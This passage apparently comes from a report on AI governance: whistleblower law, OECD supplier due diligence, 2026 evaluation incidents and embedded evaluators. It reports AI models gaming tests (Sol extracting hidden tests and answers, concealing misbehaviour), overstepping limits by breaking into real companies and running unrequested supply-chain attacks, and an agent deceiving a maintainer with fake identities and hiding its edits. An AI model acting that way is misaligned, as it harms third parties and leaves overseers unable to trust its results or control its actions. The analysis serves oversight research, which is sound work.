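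Under SB 53 she would have needed reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of 50 deaths, so her protection would have depended on showing that the same agents could do far worse. SB 53 would have helped her more inside the company, because it requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process and to send the reporter monthly updates, which OpenAI's policy does not promise for safety concerns. Developers must also share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This exclusion partly solves the problem of complaints about top executives.

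In Europe she would have had to report a breach of the AI Act. A developer that ignores a danger may be breaching it, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing the act, has run an encrypted online tool for such reports. A developer's staff can use it anonymously in any official EU language and receive replies through a secure inbox. But in June 2026 the directive did not yet protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. It may also do little for an employee in San Francisco, because it works through the laws of EU member states.

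The proposed American act would suit her best, as Sayidali and colleagues argue using the same incident. She would only need to reasonably believe that there was a substantial and specific danger, without having to name a broken law or predict a catastrophe. Companies also could not use employment contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill offers no rewards for reports.

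The bill has broad support but has made little progress. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee's chairman in favour of the bill. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500 reports that he also tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November.

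Congress could also weaken the existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would replace state safety laws for frontier models, including California's, with federal rules. One of the package's authors hoped for a vote in December. The original draft contained its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on employees would depend on whether the final version keeps them.

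### Objections to protecting whistleblowers

Companies worry most about losing secrets, which is reasonable because a competitor could save years of work by learning how a rival's best model is built. Shortly before the October dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal. The usual reply to this worry is that a report to a compliance team or regulator does not make anything public. "Right to Warn" also accepted that staff should protect trade secrets, as long as there is a proper channel for reporting risks.

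Anthropic has tried to set limits on disclosure in advance. When it agreed to give METR's staff access close to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architecture. Clear categories would have spared OpenAI's researchers some uncertainty, but they would not have resolved the underlying conflict, because the danger that worried the researchers lay in the architecture itself. The letter's proposal of an independent expert body seems the most promising for such cases, since that body could examine the secret under a duty of confidentiality.

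Reports may be mistaken or self-interested, but a developer can investigate a report without believing it, and a self-interested person can be right. An employee may see one alarming test without knowing that another team has already fixed the problem, and someone who expects to be fired may file a report to claim protection. OpenAI itself says that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith. The reasonable-belief standard protects honest mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. Checking a false alarm usually does much less harm than missing a real danger, at least while reports remain few enough for experts to read.

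Whistleblowing channels may also strain trust. Researchers who fear that a colleague will report every careless remark may stop thinking aloud, and a laboratory needs people to discuss half-formed worries. OpenAI's advice to raise safety concerns in normal discussion first is therefore sensible, but it works only if staff believe they can speak up safely in those discussions. The searches of personal phones will have made that harder to believe, whatever the three researchers did. A developer can survey its staff anonymously about whether they know about the channel, whether they would use it, and what they think would happen to them if they did.

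## Due diligence on suppliers and partners: tests that reached real companies

Staff can warn a developer only about what they see, and they see little of what happens on a supplier's computers. In the spring of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies during security tests. All four developers had used test environments from the same contractor, the AI security firm Irregular, and none seems to have known about the breaches until July.

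Due diligence should catch a contractor's mistakes before they hurt anyone. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains how to do it, for companies that develop AI, use it, or supply data, hardware or money for it.

### The OECD's six steps

The OECD asks a company to:

1. write policies on responsible conduct and put senior managers in charge of them
2. identify and assess the harm that its own work or its business partners do, or might do
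3. stop, prevent or reduce that harm
4. track whether its measures work
5. tell the public what it found and what it did
6. provide a remedy for harm that has occurred, or cooperate in one

A company with hundreds of partners cannot examine them all at once, so it has to rank the risks by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. An AI system that helps set prison sentences ranks high on gravity even if only one small court uses it. A biased welfare system that cuts off thousands of families ranks high on reach. The OECD suggests that companies set their own thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and does not combine these factors into a score. Companies should monitor both unlikely but very severe risks and likely but milder ones.

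What the company must then do depends on how it is involved in the harm.

| Involvement | One of the OECD's examples | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer trains a model on users' private data without properly informing them, and the model leaks the data | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | A firm sells staff-monitoring software to a company with a record of union busting, which uses it to dismiss organisers | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and put pressure on the other company |
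| A business relationship links it to the harm | A developer buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from labelling them | Put pressure on the supplier |

A contribution has to be substantial to count. A link can become a contribution over time, for example if the developer keeps buying the images and does nothing for the workers. The OECD calls the ability to put pressure on a partner *leverage*. It comes from contract terms, the prospect of future orders and, as a last resort, the threat to end the relationship.

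OECD Watch, a civil society network that had campaigned for stronger wording, was disappointed with the final guidance. It objects that the OECD does not set out the wide range of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also wanted more on how governments use and might misuse AI, and a plain statement that other AI standards neglect remedies and consultation with the people affected. The OECD does partly address government use, since it lists policing and border control among high-risk uses and warns companies against helping to repress peaceful protest. OECD Watch still recommends the guidance because its six steps cover matters that many other laws and standards miss.

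Because the guidance doesn't list harms, a developer could follow it closely without considering that a safety test might hurt a stranger. The OECD recommends testing the tools that companies use to measure AI risks, but only to check that they measure accurately.

### One contractor and four developers

In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The models should have had no internet access, but some of the test machines were online.

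| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Anthropic and Irregular, in Irregular's environment | Irregular | Irregular |
| Date of the test | The earliest in April | May, according to press reports | May |
| Whose systems the model entered | Three organisations | One company | Three companies |
| Who found the breach | Anthropic, by searching old test records | Irregular, which told Meta | Irregular, which told Google, though Google says it detected the breaches |
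| Time until the developer knew | About three months for the earliest | Two to three months | Two to three months |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It suspended its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. Four of the six affected the same organisation, where the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. On 27 July Anthropic informed Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations, but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

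Irregular then told its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 29 July that one of its models had entered a real website, and it published this on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case a day later, after the news site The Information reported it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective.

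Google did not comment publicly on its case until The Wall Street Journal reported it in September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its model, Gemini, stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, that no damage occurred, and that Google made sure the three companies knew. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google said it detected the incidents in July, while Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Both accounts could be true if Google investigated after hearing from Irregular.

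Google's reason for not going public was that Gemini's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped the model. That is a reasonable argument that the harm was limited, and the people most affected already knew about the incident. But Gemini had entered the systems before it stopped, and other companies that commission such tests could have used the warning in August.

The staggered announcements also misled the public about what had gone wrong. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that the incidents seem to be about model capability when described as four laboratories losing control of four models, but about supplier management when described as one badly configured test environment. Both explanations are partly true. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack even after recognising that the target was real. In July Anthropic considered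 the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, or how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By 31 August it blamed both, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

The four developers learned of these breaches because of a report about a different incident at a different company, not through routine checks on their contractor. Hugging Face detected an attack, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Anthropic read the disclosure, searched its own records and contacted Irregular, which then alerted the other developers.

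Meta seems to have contributed to the harm, as the OECD defines contributing, because its model entered the other company's systems in a test conducted for Meta, and so its activities combined with Irregular's to cause the harm. In its statement, Meta puts the fault with Irregular, which would leave Meta only linked to the harm through a business relationship. The difference matters to the company whose systems were entered, because a contributor should help to put things right. Anthropic took a stricter view of its own role and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It had told its models that they had no internet access and had run them without their usual safeguards.

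### What a developer could have asked beforehand

The table separates questions that a careful developer could have asked Irregular in March 2026 from those that depend on what happened later, because the right questions are easy to identify after an accident.

| Subject | Question for the contractor | Foreseeable or hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Can the test machines reach the internet, and who has tried it? | Foreseeable |
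| Isolation | Do the invented company names belong to anyone real? | Foreseeable |
| Isolation | Who checks the names again before each run? | Mostly hindsight |
| Authorisation | Which systems may the model attack, and do its instructions list them? | Foreseeable |
| Authorisation | What will the model do if it meets a real system after we have told it that everything is simulated? | Mostly hindsight |
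| Logging | Who watches the records during the test, and who can stop it? | Foreseeable |
| Logging | Can the monitoring tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one? | Partly hindsight |
| Duty to notify | How soon will you tell us, and the victim, if something goes wrong? | Foreseeable |
| Duty to notify | Will you tell us if another customer finds a fault in the same environment? | Partly hindsight |
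| Liability | Who compensates an outsider whom the test harms? | Foreseeable |

Asking whether the tests were isolated from the internet needed no special foresight. The tests were meant to find out whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, so the developers already thought it possible. Anthropic now says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

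It is less clear whether due diligence would have caught the problem with company names. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to a real company or website, but it missed a little-known internet address that matched one of its names. If a developer had asked about names, Irregular would have truthfully answered that it checked them. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time.

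Anthropic's instructions did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in and out of scope. Human security testers routinely work from such a statement, so a developer could have asked for one. Telling the models they were offline made things worse, because they then treated real companies as part of the exercise, but this was harder to foresee.

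Irregular argues that the breaches were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity that the testers want to see. Random checks would indeed have been very unlikely to find them. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including any of the six harmful ones would have been about 4%.

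But Anthropic found all six within two days once it looked for signs of internet access. In a test that should be offline, any internet access is a warning sign, and a monitor could look for it without judging whether each attack is legitimate. Such monitoring would work less well in tests where the contractor allows internet access on purpose, as Irregular sometimes does for realism.

**Duty to notify.** Irregular seems to have acted quickly once it knew, since OpenAI heard two days after Anthropic raised the alarm. A notification clause would not have shortened the months before that, because neither side had noticed anything to report. But it could have settled in advance who contacts the victims and what records the parties share. Irregular now wants companies to agree, before an incident, on rules for sharing such evidence.

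**Liability.** The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with Irregular or, as far as anyone has said, with the developer. A contract between the developer and the contractor can at least settle which of them pays for damage and require the contractor to carry insurance. In their accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular describe notifications and repairs but do not mention compensation.

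OpenAI has since published a list of what it will review in its dealings with outside testers. The list includes scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and notification, but not liability. Most of the listed items are ordinary questions for anyone who hires a security firm, so OpenAI's plan in August to review them suggests that it had not settled them well enough before.

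Three American agencies went further on 16 October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for advanced AI.) The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes several practices relevant to the tests, such as allowing an agent to contact only addresses on a strict list and having independent auditors assess the controls. The document did not exist in April, but the agencies based it on existing cybersecurity guidance, so a developer cannot dismiss all of it as hindsight.

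The co-founder of a security company complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices address organisations that train or test agents, not the companies those agents break into. The agencies' ten practices do include coordination with affected parties, but a company whose systems an agent entered during a test still has to wait for someone else to ask the right questions of a contractor it has never heard of.

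### When a customer vets an AI supplier

Businesses that buy AI have to check developers much as developers have to check contractors. An insurer that wants a model to summarise claims letters might start with a questionnaire. The OECD suggests asking which standards the supplier follows, what serious risks it has found, how it ranked and addressed them, how it tracks the results, and how it helps to remedy harm.

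Much of the reply will consist of documents that the supplier has already written. For example, Anthropic has a transparency report on the website of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The form has a standard question about how the company obtains training data, and lists methods such as crawling the web, licensing data and paying people to create it. Anthropic answers that it crawls the internet for public data, licenses data from others and generates more with models.

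Standard questions let the insurer compare Anthropic with competitors that answer the same form. The insurer also learns that the model was trained on text from the open web, which it may want to discuss with its lawyers. It cannot tell from this answer whether Anthropic had the right to use a particular text.

Anthropic also points to its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI systems. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because an outside body awards the certificate. But the certificate doesn't show how often the model misreads a claims letter. The insurer could find out by running the model on a few hundred old letters and comparing the summaries with those its staff wrote. The OECD recommends that customers run such independent tests where they can.

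The contract then makes the supplier's answers binding. The insurer might require the supplier to give notice before replacing the model, report incidents by a set deadline, and not train on claimants' letters. If the insurer finds out that the supplier has broken one of these promises, it can bring a claim against the supplier.

### Verification and audit rights

A supplier may give a wrong answer because it wants the sale or, less obviously, because it doesn't know the facts. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines used in the 2026 tests were online, so an honest answer about whether they were isolated would probably have been wrong. Checking required someone to try to open an outside website from a test machine.

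Suppliers' accounts of an incident also need checking. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario and that the cases were "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. An outside expert told The Record that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one, and accused Irregular of wordplay. Irregular also said it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Xinhua's report suggests that the account appeared before Google's confirmation. If so, its first readers could not have known that Google was one of those customers.

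Companies in general publish commitments much more often than they report acting on them. The OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook* (2026) examined the public disclosures of the world's 10,000 largest listed companies. It found that 69% had published a commitment on at least one issue such as forced labour, corruption or greenhouse gases, and about 40% had made commitments covering their supply chains. Only a minority reported meaningful measures to find and address harm. These figures are not about AI, and some companies may do more than they publish, but the findings are a good reason not to accept a policy document as proof of what a company does.

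An *audit right* is a contract term that allows the customer, or someone it appoints, to inspect the supplier's records, systems or premises. With such a right, a developer could have sent an engineer to Irregular to test the isolation and read a week of network records, which would have given it evidence that the supplier had not selected. An audit right also gives the supplier a reason to answer questions more carefully and keep its records, because the customer may check them.

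The right to inspect does little good unless the developer uses it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which leaves hardly any time to inspect the test environment before each round. The developer would have to inspect it between rounds and require the contractor to report any later changes.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because Irregular tests unreleased models for competing companies. Meta would not want Google's engineers reading its test records. The customers could appoint one independent auditor to examine the shared environment and send the findings to each of them. The OECD supports such cooperation as long as it complies with competition law. It also advises companies to concentrate their checks on *control points*, firms that deal with many others and that regulators or auditors already examine or soon will. Irregular meets the first condition,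 and a single inspection could have protected four developers.

A small customer has less leverage. Anthropic has no reason to let every insurance company that uses its models inspect its offices, and the OECD acknowledges that buyers may find it hard or impossible to stop buying from the few firms that develop general-purpose AI. A small customer can run its own tests, ask for the full audit report behind a certificate, or join with other buyers to demand an inspection that none of them could get alone.

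## Evaluation by independent outside experts: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

An insurer can check whether a model summarises letters correctly but could hardly find out whether it can break into a network or do AI research by itself. Two specialist groups tested OpenAI's models for such abilities in 2026. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in June. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examined a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September.

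### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for it. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and recorded how often it succeeded. METR's method fits a curve to such results, which in simplified form is

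$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and $\beta$ sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Sol's cheating made its time horizon difficult to calculate, because the result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

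| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. In an invented example, a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, cheating four times and failing twice. Its success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success, and 67% if they discard the cheated attempts.

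Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a strong model's time horizon, so the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure, about seven working weeks, is an extrapolation because it is far longer than any task in the set. Even the 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some tasks if it had not cheated. Transformer notes that this figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

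METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI, which supplied those scores.

OpenAI launched Sol on 26 June, the same day METR published its findings, which gave OpenAI no reason to wait. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released the model to a small group of partners at the US government's request and planned a general release within weeks.

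METR knew from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI had shared that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. It was reassured in one respect: OpenAI had noticed and reported these faults, so it would probably notice worse ones. METR also listed OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models in internal use as a good practice. Two weeks later, agents in the hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using its usual monitoring in that test, and METR could not have seen that gap from outside. METR had warned in the same post that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a developer's monitoring, because this takes deep access to internal systems.

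### UK AISI's runs on the live internet

Evaluators can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. The models had to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

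In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took two, both in the same run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

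In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected something opened the code in an isolated environment, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

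UK AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped the tests within an hour. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the runs.

The misbehavior had several causes. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and some that they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI's agents had likewise been working on impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. But the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

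Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no filters. UK AISI largely accepts the criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that every task is solvable, and it intends to have METR review the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

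The open-source project's maintainers carried much of the risk of a test they had not agreed to take part in. This is a reason for strict rules for evaluators, but not for leaving testing to developers, whose own tests and contractors caused similar breaches that year.

### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested Astra for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, so no real maintainer was at risk, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. In a *supply-chain attack*, a hacker plants malicious code in a component that other people install. Astra carried out such attacks unasked, on targets outside its assigned scope. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

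The tests involved hacking tasks, and the version of Astra on public sale has its filters on, so ordinary users should not expect it to attack somebody in three out of ten sessions. The comparison with Sol is more informative, since Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often. But because the figures count completed attacks, Astra may have scored higher partly because it is better at hacking, and not only because it is more willing to act outside its scope.

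OpenAI, by contrast, had concluded in Astra's system card that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. It had run both models in a simulation of internal tasks from Codex, its programming tool. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. One of the 34 was for taking a service's credentials and using them to read Slack messages. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

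Both results can be true, since a model might behave better during routine programming and worse when its task is to attack something. A company that wants help with its website could reasonably give more weight to OpenAI's figure, while a firm that lets agents run security tests should worry more about UK AISI's. Without the outside test, the public would have seen only the favourable comparison.

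It is harder to tell what OpenAI did with the result. OpenAI had concluded from its own investigation that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and had required safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Those safeguards address the danger that UK AISI measured. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported, and UK AISI published on 28 September, so it is unclear from the dates whether the finding influenced the launch.

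### What evaluators can learn that reporters cannot

Evaluators can count failures as a share of all attempts. Hugging Face could describe what one group of agents did to it, but could not know how many other groups had stayed within their limits. If evaluators test each of two models 100 times and see 29 attacks from one and six from the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 21 to 39% and 3 to 12%). Evaluators can also run both models on the same tasks, so the comparison does not depend on which model has more users or gets more press attention.

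Outside researchers sometimes calculate rates too. Nasr and colleagues did so for the ChatGPT training-data flaw and tested other companies' models for comparison. In principle a volunteer can calculate a rate, but few people who write to a developer have the skill or time.

A volunteer cannot test a version without safeguards, or one that the developer has not released. UK AISI needed Astra without its classifiers to see what the model itself would do. If it had tested the public version, a low score might only have shown that the filters worked, and a user who got around them would have been using a model that nobody outside OpenAI had tested. Access before release also gives the developer a chance to act before customers are exposed. It does not address risks inside the company, where staff may use a model for months before its launch. METR explained in a January 2025 post why testing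 before release is not an adequate framework by itself.

### How independent were the two evaluations?

The answer depends on who pays, who chooses the evaluator, how much access and time the evaluator has, and who may publish.

Money is the smallest problem in these two cases, because neither UK AISI nor METR needs OpenAI's fees to survive. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, and METR is a non-profit that raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

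OpenAI has more influence over the choice of evaluator, because neither group could have tested an unreleased model without its cooperation. OpenAI could invite a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it takes no money from it. This pressure is probably stronger on a small non-profit than on a government institute.

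METR had deeper access to Sol than a customer would. Through an API, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and read their full chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks, but METR could not inspect OpenAI's monitoring systems as part of this work. UK AISI had a version of Astra without classifiers. This was enough to measure how often the model attacked, but tests of a finished model cannot show what in its training caused the behaviour.

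METR does not say how long it worked on Sol, so readers cannot judge how much it might have missed. With more time, for example, it might have written new long tasks that were harder to cheat on.

METR's independence was weakest in publication. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions or its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Less than a month after Astra's launch, UK AISI published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, which is some evidence of its independence in practice.

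### The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By late November both companies had signed agreements, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture does badly on the first test of independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, a tie that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out.

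Anthropic's agreement with METR is much stronger. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* (UA.News, citing TechCrunch) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot block them and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the reason.

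This is the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information than METR but need no approval to publish. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's level to interpret an outside evaluation of a Claude model.

OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November.

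| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment is still under discussion |
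| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed arrangement. Apollo's team can examine code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so that readers can place less trust in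 a conclusion whose main evidence is missing.

The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. An unapproved researcher who wanted to mention a worrying message board would therefore risk the company learning of the conversation. After the October dismissals, Mikita Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

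Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

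These are reasonable features for a first trial, and Mowshowitz is right that nobody forced OpenAI to go this far. But he points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Goodfire's work resembles ordinary contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

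Anthropic has therefore come close to keeping its pledge with one evaluator, while OpenAI has so far fallen short of what Altman promised. Both arrangements are too new to judge by their findings. An earlier, narrower exercise at OpenAI is encouraging. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

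### Reasons not to rely on outsiders, and some replies

Few groups can do this work. METR assessed Sol, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, works inside Anthropic, will examine a training run at OpenAI, and may review UK AISI's July runs. If METR tends to overlook some kind of problem, much of the outside scrutiny of the industry will miss it too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem was money, because evaluators need a way to support themselves. Large consulting firms could supply staff quickly, but they are likely to have other business with the developers, as Accenture does.

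To address the shortage of auditors, Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that their number should grow fast without a fall in quality. They propose four levels of assurance so that customers and governments can tell how thorough an audit is. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Audits would cover a company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, so he has an interest in the idea. The levels are still useful for describing what a developer has bought. OpenAI's pilots, with short terms and agreed questions, would probably rank near the bottom.

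Developers also worry about their secrets, and evaluators do get attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. For some tests, neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. Both sides approved the software in advance. The encrypted questions and the model then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google could not train its model on the questions beforehand, and AVERI never held the model. The method suits tests with fixed questions but would not help someone who needs to interview engineers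 or read months of records.

The shortness of a visit matters less when the question is narrow, as METR and Redwood's three weeks at OpenAI show, but it is a serious problem for questions about a company's habits. Staff may be on their best behaviour for an evaluator who stays six weeks, and the evaluator cannot know whether managers will still delay a launch for safety reasons months later. Longer placements, such as METR's at Anthropic, are the obvious solution, although evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year may start to think like them.

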